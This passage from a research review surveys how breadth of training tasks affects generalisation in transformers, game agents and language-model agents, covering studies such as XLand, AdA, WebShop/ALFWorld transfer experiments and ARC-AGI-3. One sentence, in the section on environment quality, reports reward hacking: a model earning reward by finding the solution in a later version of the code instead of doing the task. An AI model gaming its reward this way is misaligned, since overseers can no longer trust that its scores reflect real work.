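The clearest measurements of task spread come from experiments on transformers. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* used almost the same regression problem as Raventós and colleagues, but the hidden vector for each task had length one, so each task was a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the angle $\phi$ from the pole to the edge of the cap set their spread. At 180 degrees, the cap covered the whole sphere.

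With caps smaller than about 120 degrees, the networks predicted well on new tasks inside the cap and badly on tasks far outside it. From about 120 degrees up, they did equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. This threshold stayed about the same when the experimenters changed the number of dimensions or used networks with two, three or ten layers. It rose to about 135 degrees when they added noise to the examples.

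A cap of 120 degrees is most of the sphere. In $d$ dimensions, it covers a share

$$\frac{\int_0^{\phi} \sin^{d-2}\theta \, d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi} \sin^{d-2}\theta \, d\theta}$$

of the surface. This is 75% in three dimensions and about 94% in the ten dimensions of the main experiments. The networks did generalise to a region they had never seen, but in ten dimensions that region was only about 6% of the possible tasks.

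The networks' success on the side opposite the cap is still surprising, because the best possible predictor for the training distribution would assume that every task lies inside the cap and so would fail there. The networks succeeded because they had not learned that assumption. Narrower training also had a benefit. Given only a few examples, networks trained on small caps predicted new tasks inside those caps better than ordinary least squares, the standard method that works for any task.

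The experimenters also trained 480 networks, varying the spread of the tasks and their number, from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on few tasks from a wide cap did badly even on new tasks from the same cap. Networks trained on many tasks generalised only inside the cap if it was narrow, but everywhere if it was wide. This is direct evidence of the trade-off in the pole example, since widening the cap helped only when there were enough tasks to cover it.

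### Spreading tasks in the direction of the test

A wide spread may be of little use if the test tasks vary in a different way. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* describes each distribution of regression tasks by a covariance matrix, which records how much the tasks vary in each direction. A simple measure of the mismatch between training and test is

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\text{tr}\left(C_{\text{test}}\, C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\right),$$

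where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\text{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. Take two dimensions, with a variance of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other during training. If the test tasks vary in the same way, the measure is 1. If the two variances trade places, it is 4.6, because most of the variation is now in a direction where the training tasks barely differed. If all the variation lies in the direction with more variance in training, the measure falls to 0.56, so some test distributions are easier than the training distribution itself.

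The paper derives a fuller measure that also accounts for noise and for limited numbers of tasks and examples. In a two-layer transformer, the rank correlation between this measure and error across test distributions was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple measure.

When the test tasks varied mainly in directions in which the training tasks varied little, adding training tasks could increase the error. With few training tasks, concentrating them on fewer directions than the test tasks used gave lower error than matching the test distribution, because the model learned those directions well instead of learning all of them poorly. Too much concentration increased the error, and the advantage of concentrating tasks shrank as their number grew.

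These calculations are for an exactly solvable model that predicts numbers and takes no actions, but they give a reason to doubt that a small set of training tasks should always cover everything an agent might encounter.

### Training on easy, mixed or hard levels

Task difficulty has a separate effect on reinforcement learning agents because an agent that never finds a reward learns nothing. In *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2020) trained agents on 100,000 easy, 100,000 hard or 100,000 mixed-difficulty levels, then tested them all on new mixed-difficulty levels. The agents had memory and played each level twice, so they could explore on the first attempt and go straight to the target on the second.

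Training only on hard levels could prevent the agents from learning at all. The effect of training only on easy levels depended on the game. In Heist, agents trained this way could do well on new mixed levels. In a version of CoinRun where the coin could be at either end of the level, only the agents trained on mixed levels generalised.

Alver and Precup attribute this to the danger of exploring. An agent in Heist can explore safely on its first attempt and learn where things are. In CoinRun it may die before it finds anything useful, and harder levels contain more ways to die. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two games.

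### Very broad training in XLand

The AI laboratory DeepMind (2021) wanted agents that could react to completely new conditions instead of learning one game at a time, so it trained them on a broad mix of tasks. It built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates landscapes, movable objects and games for up to three players. Each player has a goal made up of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, and earns reward for every time step in which it meets the goal. A task combines a landscape, a game and the policies of the other players.

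In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on about 700,000 games and tested them on 11,746 tasks whose games and landscapes they had kept out of training. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of these tasks. The researchers judged the rest impossible even for a person, mostly because they required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

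The agent needs to meet its goal in only one of 900 time steps to earn some reward, so its scores on 42 hand-designed tasks are more informative. On these tasks, it met its goal for an average of 585 steps, at least 65% of the best possible score. The tasks included Hide and Seek and Capture the Flag, which the agent had never played.

However, the new games used familiar parts. The training set excluded Hide and Seek but included games in which the agent had to see another player. Success at the new games shows that the agent could combine conditions in new ways, which is easier than coping with a new kind of condition. One hand-made task went further by placing the target on an upper floor with no ramp, an arrangement the training generator could not produce. In the run the paper describes, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then climbed it. Stooke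 and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may simply have learned to disturb its surroundings when it did not know what to do.

These results depended heavily on how the training tasks were chosen, as well as on their breadth. During training, a filter rejected a proposed task if the agent already did it very well, if the agent did no better than a player pressing buttons at random, or if the random player could do it well enough. As the agent improved, the filter selected different tasks. When the researchers removed the filter but kept the rest of the method, including the task generator, the agent's score on its weaker test tasks (at the 10th percentile) fell by about 65%.

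### AdA and its larger task pools

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand with rules that change objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. The agent, called AdA, attempts each task several times and remembers its earlier attempts, but its network does not change during a test.

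AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion XLand tasks, made by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, it improved with further attempts on more than 80%. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved at about the same rate as human players. It failed a few that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA got very little practice at them even with 25 billion tasks.

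The team also compared a pool of 25 billion tasks with one of 200 million. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, particularly the ones they found hardest. The difference was greater for the larger of two networks, and the team suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool.

The main agent could have attempted no more than about 5% of the 25 billion tasks in the pool, because it trained for 100 billion steps and each attempt lasts at least 75. The larger pool came from the same kinds of landscape and game as the smaller one. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of more tasks from a broad generator, but not the effect of making the generator broader while keeping the number of tasks the same.

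Another experiment came closer to this by comparing two task pools of equal size, one more complex than the other. Enlarging the network helped less with the simpler pool. But it tested each agent on tasks from its own kind of pool, so the result does not show which agent would do better on the same new tasks.

The choice of tasks from the pool mattered again. Drawing them uniformly gave much worse results than using either a filter like the one in the earlier XLand work or a version of the regret-based method, prioritised level replay. Prioritised level replay did better than the filter, mainly when the agent had many attempts at each task. The team trained each version of the agent only once for this comparison, but reports that results varied little between runs.

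### Covering more kinds of task with fewer examples

In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) contrast the billions of tasks used to train AdA with their own much smaller range. They trained transformers to copy expert play in up to 12 kinds of dungeon game from the MiniHack suite, where a program generates each game's levels. They then showed the transformers one expert demonstration of an unfamiliar kind of game and let them play it. The study uses imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it measures the effect of adding whole kinds of task.

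Performance on new kinds of game improved as the number of kinds used in training rose from one to eight, then levelled off. Adding more levels of a single kind also helped, but made little difference beyond about 30,000. Raparthy and colleagues suggest that the extra levels added too little variety, and that the benefit of extra kinds may depend on how similar they are to the test games.

An analysis of a transformer's play in eight unfamiliar games suggests that broader training might prevent only some of its failures. In a game about crossing lava, the transformer earned little reward and did not follow the demonstration, probably because the game was too different from those it had trained on. Training on a greater variety of games might help with this. In a game about crossing a narrow river, it usually chose the same action as the expert but still scored badly, because one mistake could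 leave it unable to recover, so it would need to play more reliably to do better.

### When breadth lowers the risk and when it moves it

Few experiments with acting agents test the trade-off directly. Alver and Precup changed the mix while keeping the number of levels and the test the same, but they used 100,000 levels, which is not a small budget. The best evidence about small budgets comes from the sequence models, which do not act.

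On that evidence, widening the mix is most likely to help an agent that already does well on new tasks of the kinds it trains on. Such an agent probably has more examples of each kind than it needs, so tasks of other kinds can replace some of them. If an agent still does poorly on new tasks of familiar kinds, spreading the same number of training tasks over more kinds will probably make it worse at the familiar ones before it improves on others. Clusters are less of a problem when the agent can tell which one it is in, or when they are similar enough that practice in one helps in another.

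If a broader mix of tasks leaves out variation that matters after deployment, it shifts the risk to other situations instead of removing it. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had trained with many different obstacles and colours, but the coin was always at the end of the level. AdA could handle a huge range of objects and rules, but it could not use one object to move another. Agents trained on such broad mixes fail less often, and their failures occur in situations that the designers' task generator rarely or never produces.

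## What happens to language-model agents trained on one environment

The evidence so far suggests that wide pretraining prevents only part of the overfitting that game-playing agents show. Before a language model acts in any environment, it has trained on text about shops, kitchens, laboratories and puzzles, so an agent built on it does not have to learn from a few hundred tasks what a fridge is or how a search box works. Agents trained on one environment usually do well on new tasks there, but they improve little in other environments, and some become worse than before training.

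### Training on one environment at a time

*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a January 2026 study led by researchers at Meta, used four environments that describe everything in text:

- WebShop is a simulated online shop. The agent receives a request, such as a small long-sleeved shirt for under 30 dollars, and has to search, open product pages and buy a match.
- ALFWorld is a simulated household. A typical task is to find two knives and put them in a drawer.
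- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid without getting it stuck against a wall.
- SciWorld is a simulated laboratory. In one task, the agent has to find out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity.

The agent was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so later training could not have lowered its scores there. The Meta team therefore prepared two starting models. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. The second was warmed up by imitating recorded play, mostly expert demonstrations in SciWorld, with some of the first model's play in ALFWorld and WebShop.

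The team then trained each starting model for 150 steps on one environment, tested it on the others, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The table shows the success rates in percent. It leaves out SciWorld for the first model, whose success rate there stayed near zero.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, at the start | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | – |
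| First model, trained on ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| First model, trained on WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | – |
| First model, trained on Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | – |
| Second model, at the start | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Second model, trained on ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Second model, trained on WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Second model, trained on Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
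| Second model, trained on SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training the first model on WebShop raised its score there by 23.6 points and cut its ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 10.8%. Of the 18 scores in environments where an agent had not just trained, 16 fell and the other two rose by less than two points. The WebShop scores of the ALFWorld-trained models are less certain because another table in the paper lists different values for them, 10.8% and 17.8%.

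The first model could hardly do any WebShop tasks before it trained on them for 20 steps, so its fall from 34.4% to about 15% is largely the loss of a newly learned skill. It had reached 25.8% in ALFWorld without any training there, so its fall to 10.8% is better evidence that narrow training can damage abilities a model already has.

### Longer observations and longer plans

The drop in performance elsewhere depended on the training environment. The second model's average score in the other three environments fell by 2.2 points after training on SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld.

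*Paying Less Generalization Tax* links this order to how much information the agent has to process at each step and how long a plan the task requires. The paper measures the first by the average length of an observation, which was 3,114 characters in Sokoban, 3,063 in WebShop, 2,851 in SciWorld and 1,572 in ALFWorld. It measures the second by the average number of steps an agent took, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. The averages were 44.0 in Sokoban, 43.5 in SciWorld, 42.0 in ALFWorld and 33.9 in WebShop. Sokoban and SciWorld, which combined long observations with long plans, did the least damage.

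The realism of the training environment made no clear difference. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve walking between rooms and handling objects, yet the second model scored 10.0% on SciWorld after training on ALFWorld and 13.0% after training on Sokoban's bare grid.

The researchers call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive because they had only four environments. With two properties to choose from, it is easy to find an explanation that fits a ranking of four environments. ALFWorld's plans were also only 1.5 steps shorter than SciWorld's, and because failures count as 50 steps, the measure partly reflects how hard the model found each environment.

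A rival explanation is that agents lose more elsewhere when they learn more in training. The second model gained most from training on ALFWorld and least from SciWorld, and its losses elsewhere were also largest after ALFWorld and smallest after SciWorld. To test this explanation, the researchers doubled the training on Sokoban, which raised the second model's gain there from 35.7 to 68.4 points. Its average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, about the same as after training on WebShop but still less than after ALFWorld. How much an agent learns therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the difference between environments.

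### Adding irrelevant text

The Meta team could not lengthen the plans in an environment without changing its tasks, so it lengthened the observations by adding irrelevant text to roughly half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, the text described extra objects, such as a rusty pan near the sink. In Sokoban, it described rubble and broken crates beyond the walls, and in WebShop, it listed advertisements and unsuitable products. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Adding too little text had no noticeable effect, and adding too much made the tasks hard to learn.

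Agents trained with the added text did better in other environments than those trained without it in 11 of 15 comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. After training on Sokoban, the first model scored 24.8% in WebShop with the text and 15.0% without it. After training on WebShop, the second model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld with the text and 17.0% without it. This was the only one of the 15 cases in which an agent ended above its starting score, so the text mostly made the drop in scores smaller.

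This is consistent with the Sonic experiment, in which agents did better when experimenters hid an irrelevant scoreboard. The scoreboard was harmful because it reliably tracked the agent's position. Randomly chosen text predicts nothing, so an agent that relies on it gets less reward in training, which pushes it to use relevant information instead.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* presents its experiment with added random text as causal evidence that richer observations improve transfer. The experiment is stronger evidence that the method is useful than that richness causes the improvement, because random text makes observations more varied as well as longer. Variety alone might explain the improvement, as it may have when experimenters covered random parts of the screen in CoinRun. Adding the same long passage to every observation would help separate the effect of length from that of variety.

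### Warm-up training and step-by-step reasoning

The warm-up reduced the loss of skill in the environments it covered. Training on Sokoban cut the first model's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the second model, which had the warm-up, fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The second model also lost less in ALFWorld. Its warm-up data for these two environments came from the first model's play, including failed attempts, so exposure to an environment may be enough to help a model keep its skill there.

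The effect was reversed in Sokoban, which was not in the warm-up data. After training on WebShop, the first model scored 12.8% in Sokoban, about the same as at the start, while the second model fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. The warm-up itself had not lowered the Sokoban score, but it seems to have made the skill more vulnerable to later training. The differences are only a few points on low scores, though they also appeared after training on ALFWorld.

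All these agents wrote out their reasoning before each action. When the Meta team removed the reasoning in both training and testing, 13 of the 17 scores it reported for other environments fell. The most extreme case was the second model trained on ALFWorld, which scored 30.5% in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

The models sometimes did better in their training environment without reasoning. The first model reached 77.0% in ALFWorld without reasoning and 73.0% with it. The second gained 60.7 points in Sokoban without reasoning and 35.7 with it. The researchers suggest that an agent that acts directly can learn shortcuts specific to its training environment, and that reasoning step by step makes it less likely to overfit to them. This is plausible, but they report no starting scores for models that do not reason, and such a model might do badly in WebShop whatever it had trained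 on.

### Transfer from easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, published a similar study in March 2026 and found more encouraging results. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five environments: WebShop; ALFWorld; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it makes items from *Minecraft* recipes; and BabyAI, a grid world where it follows instructions.

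They first tested agents on new tasks within one environment. They divided the tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them, then trained agents only on the easy tasks. In WebShop, the larger model's score on hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it only a little further, to 81.4. The smaller model gained even more in ALFWorld, where its score on hard tasks rose from 8.0 to 82.0.

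SearchQA was the exception. Training on easy questions raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 10.4 to just 21.1. But training on hard questions raised it only to 27.0, so the main obstacle was probably the difficulty of the questions rather than a failure to transfer.

Training on easy tasks first and then hard ones often gave the best results. In BabyAI, the larger model scored 90.2 overall with this order, compared with 87.2 with easy tasks alone and 86.5 with hard tasks alone. Ordering tasks this way deliberately creates the kind of curriculum that is implicit in large sets of game levels.

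The gains were much smaller in other environments, as the next table shows. Each figure is a change in points from the untrained model, and "others" is the average over the four environments the agent did not train on.

| Trained on | 3 billion, same environment | 3 billion, others | 7 billion, same environment | 7 billion, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
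| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

Some individual scores rose or fell much more than the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Xi and colleagues illustrate this gain with an example in which the untrained agent pasted the whole request into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details and picked them out of the results.

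Training on BabyAI, by contrast, cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list and could not produce valid actions in environments without one. If so, the list was a spurious cue in the interface. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

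The kinds of mistakes also changed. In WebShop, losing track of the situation or of earlier actions accounted for 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. Agents trained elsewhere may have general knowledge of shops but still lose track of relevant details across many long pages.

### Why one study finds losses and the other gains

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of training methods measure whether a model retains its existing abilities, not whether it acquires new ones. The Meta study mostly tested retention, since its researchers gave their models some skill in the test environments beforehand and measured how much of it they kept. Xi and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-trained models, which may have had more to gain from habits that help in any environment, such as giving actions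 in the right format.

Improvement also depends on the test environment. In the Fudan results, agents trained elsewhere improved in all 16 cases when tested in TextCraft or BabyAI, but in only 12 of 24 when tested in WebShop, SearchQA or ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues attribute this partly to TextCraft and BabyAI requiring less background knowledge. They also note that ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens", for every invalid action, which gives an unfamiliar agent little help. The Meta study used neither TextCraft nor BabyAI.

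This cannot be the whole explanation, because the studies' results also differ for the two environments they share. Training on ALFWorld raised the WebShop scores of both Qwen models, by 6.6 and 5.7 points, but lowered those of both Llama models. Training on WebShop raised the smaller Qwen model's ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 23.1 but lowered the larger one's slightly, from 26.6 to 24.1. The ALFWorld scores of both Llama models fell by more than that.

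Scoring may account for part of this disagreement. In the Fudan study, WebShop gives partial credit, so an agent can raise its score by buying something closer to the request, whereas the Meta team counted only complete successes. The studies also used different model families and step limits, and neither varied the three factors one at a time. The most informative next experiment would be to run the Llama and Qwen models from comparable starting points with the same scoring.

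Both studies found that agents improved far more in their training environment than in others. The largest average gain in other environments was 6.65 points, about a seventh of what the same agent gained in TextCraft, where it trained.

### Whether reinforcement learning memorises less than imitation

Reinforcement learning may still harm generalization less than the main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that handles text and images.

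In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions explained the new rule. The starting model scored 11.5% under the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0%, while supervised training of the same starting model lowered it to 3.4%.

The contrast was greater in a navigation task, where the model learned to give compass directions and then had to give relative ones, such as left and right. The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised training.

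Such a low score suggests that the model was ignoring the new instructions, not that it had forgotten how to navigate. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in Sokoban. Models trained on the commands up, down, left and right usually failed when told to use numbers instead. The researchers then kept the instruction to use numbers but made the game accept only the old words. The models succeeded at close to their rate on ordinary training tasks, so they could still solve the puzzles and were disregarding the instructions.

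Much like the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin, the models could earn a perfect score in training without reading the command names, because the names never changed. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names with random words in each training example, the models did much better with new names, and their success in the fake version collapsed.

Larger grids and extra boxes required another change, adding worked reasoning to the training examples. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on the two tasks in the study. However, the worked reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, so the supervised results depended partly on reinforcement learning.

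Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another imbalance in the usual comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised training. A model trained by reinforcement learning makes several attempts at each problem, eight in their experiments, while a supervised model is typically given one correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training with one solution per problem did worse.

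The difference disappeared when the supervised model was trained on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used. There were about 138,000 of these, including about 98,000 with wrong answers. Supervised training did better than reinforcement learning when a tenth of the attempts came from a larger model and the rest came, as before, from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

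The supervised model improved because it saw more solutions to problems from the same collection, not a wider range of problems. Hou and colleagues identified 138 solution methods in their data and found that larger training sets covered more of the rare ones. A model may therefore learn more from the same set of tasks if it sees many different ways of solving each one.

*MEM1* (2025) found that reinforcement learning had a clear advantage over supervised training for agents that act over several turns. Its agents trained on tasks with two questions, and the supervised agent also trained on tasks with one and three. On tasks with eight questions, the agent trained by reinforcement learning answered an average of 1.87 correctly and the supervised agent 0.03. With 16 questions, the averages were 1.90 and zero. However, the reinforcement-learning agent's share of correct answers fell from 23%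 to 12% as the number of questions doubled.

Reinforcement learning also does not reliably repair a model that has already overfit. When Chu and colleagues applied it after too much supervised training, the model kept using the training rule. When they skipped supervised training, their base model's answers were too disorganised for reinforcement learning to work.

### Training on a single example

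Surprising evidence for the value of pretraining comes from mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small Qwen model on a single problem. One choice of problem raised its score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

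In another run, the only training problem was about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model's accuracy on it approached 100% within 100 steps, but its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps afterwards. The model clearly overfit only after about 1,400 steps, or some 1.4 million attempts at the problem. Its reasoning on that problem then mixed correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages, but it still reasoned normally on the test problems and scored well.

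A game-playing agent trained on a single level would have memorised it and learned almost nothing else. The most likely reason for the difference is that the language model had little left to learn. It could already do most of the steps in the sail problem before training. Wang and colleagues found that, for some training examples, much of the improvement may have come from correcting the format of the model's answers, and the same was true of training on the full set. Encouraging varied outputs, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points.

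*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) warns that results on MATH-500 and similar benchmarks may be unreliable for Qwen2.5 models, which probably saw problems from them during pretraining. Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since Wang and colleagues also report substantial gains with a Llama model. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) later found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem could improve reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

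A model answers all these questions in a single turn, and the form of the task hardly changes between subjects. A model that learns to set out its reasoning and finish with a clear answer can therefore do the same in every subject. WebShop and ALFWorld differ in their actions, observations and responses to mistakes, so less of what an agent learns in one applies to the other. This may be why training on one problem can help across several sciences, while training on a whole environment raises scores in another by only a few points.

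### Frontier models and unseen games

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and claims about what language models cannot do in unfamiliar environments have quickly become outdated. Julian Togelius and colleagues wrote in a 2026 paper, quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, that if a language model plays a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure".

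ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based game environments with no instructions and no stated goal. In early results, people solved all of them, but every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar game with the help of software written by hand for it, but zero on an unfamiliar game.

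The scores were so low partly because of how they are calculated. A level's score is the number of actions a skilled human player took divided by the number the model took, squared and capped at 1. A model that solved every level but took ten times as many actions as the human would score only 1%.

Pretraining sometimes misled these models into applying knowledge from the wrong game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs in which models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for the brick-breaking game Breakout.

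The test set-up also caused difficulty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to keep rediscovering the rules, which can look like an inability to learn them.

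Results from newer models then overturned the claim that failure was almost certain, at least for games of this kind. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It often turned a new game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the set-up that preserves reasoning.

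It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond the benchmark's style of game. Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% before GPT-6 Astra appeared, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. On another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre. The format of ARC-AGI-3 was already public when Anthropic developed the model, but that does not show what the company trained it on.

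Togelius and colleagues also propose a harder test, in which a model would have to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on any of them, in about the time a person would need. Many of these games are far more open-ended than the small puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and some have no clear definition of winning.

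## What adding more environments buys

Agents trained on one environment gain little in others, so AI laboratories train them on many. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes the bet that an agent will acquire general skills if it learns to do millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments. One such skill is making progress on an open-ended job for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Supporters expect the agent to work out a job it hasn't practised during a single session, from what it reads and tries. They accept that training takes vastly more examples than a person would need, because a laboratory pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

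Training on more environments may reduce overfitting, as training on more levels did in Procgen and training on more games did in XLand. But a new environment usually takes far more work to make than a new level, because a program can generate levels, while people have built most environments by hand.

### Prices, quality and jobs that nobody can replay

For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Each task, made up of an instruction and a way to grade the result, usually costs $200 to $2,000. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

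At these prices, adding environments is expensive. Suppose a laboratory buys 100 tasks at $1,000 each. It pays $120,000 in total if all the tasks use one $20,000 website copy, and $300,000 if they are spread over copies of ten different websites. If each copy costs $300,000 instead, the totals are $400,000 and $3.1 million. The laboratory therefore needs to know how much more an agent learns from ten tasks in each of ten environments than from 100 tasks in one.

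The need for quality also limits the supply of environments. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the code it is supposed to fix. Tasks must also be hard but possible, and several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts. One researcher complained that many website copies were too buggy to be useful. A bad task wastes the money spent on training as well as its purchase price, and one estimate that Barber and Denain cite puts the computing cost of training at about $2,400 per task.

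A more basic objection is that nobody can build an environment for some jobs. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task from the same starting point, and comparing the attempts shows which actions made the difference. Nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times, and the result may take years. The essay on Patel's website argues that agents will have to learn such jobs from scarce real experience, which current training methods use very inefficiently. Supporters of the bet reply that skills from the simulated jobs will carry over. The essay treats this as an open empirical question.

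### New tasks, new content and new rules

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, complain that researchers use "environment scaling" for several different things. They define an environment as a set of executable rules:

$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, \mathcal{O}, \Omega, \mathcal{Y}).$$

The states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$ and transitions $T$ are those of a decision process. $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations, $\Omega$ determines what the agent observes in each state, and $\mathcal{Y}$ covers feedback such as rewards and test results. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a test of success without changing the rules. In an online shop, requesting a red shirt instead of a blue one creates a new task, while removing the search box, so that the agent has to browse by category, creates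 a new environment.

In a position paper without an experiment of its own, Zhang and colleagues argue that practising more tasks makes an agent better under one set of rules, but that it must train under new rules to learn how to work out the behaviour of an unfamiliar environment. They accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under the same rules.

They also propose a way to stop trivial variants from counting as new environments. The distance between two environments is

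$$d(\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{E}') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, \mathcal{E}),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, \mathcal{E}')\big),$$

where $z_{1:H}$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula takes the policy from a chosen set $\Pi$ that best reveals the difference. If the distance is zero, none of these policies can tell the environments apart, however different their code.

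A positive distance doesn't prove that the rules differ, because two shops with identical buttons but different products also produce different records. Designers can therefore vary an environment's content (its names, facts and documents) separately from its tasks and rules.

Published counts of environments mix all three. Barber and Denain note that one copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while programming environments often contain a single task each. A thousand programming environments may therefore be a thousand tasks with much the same rules.

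### From zero to 1,978 environments

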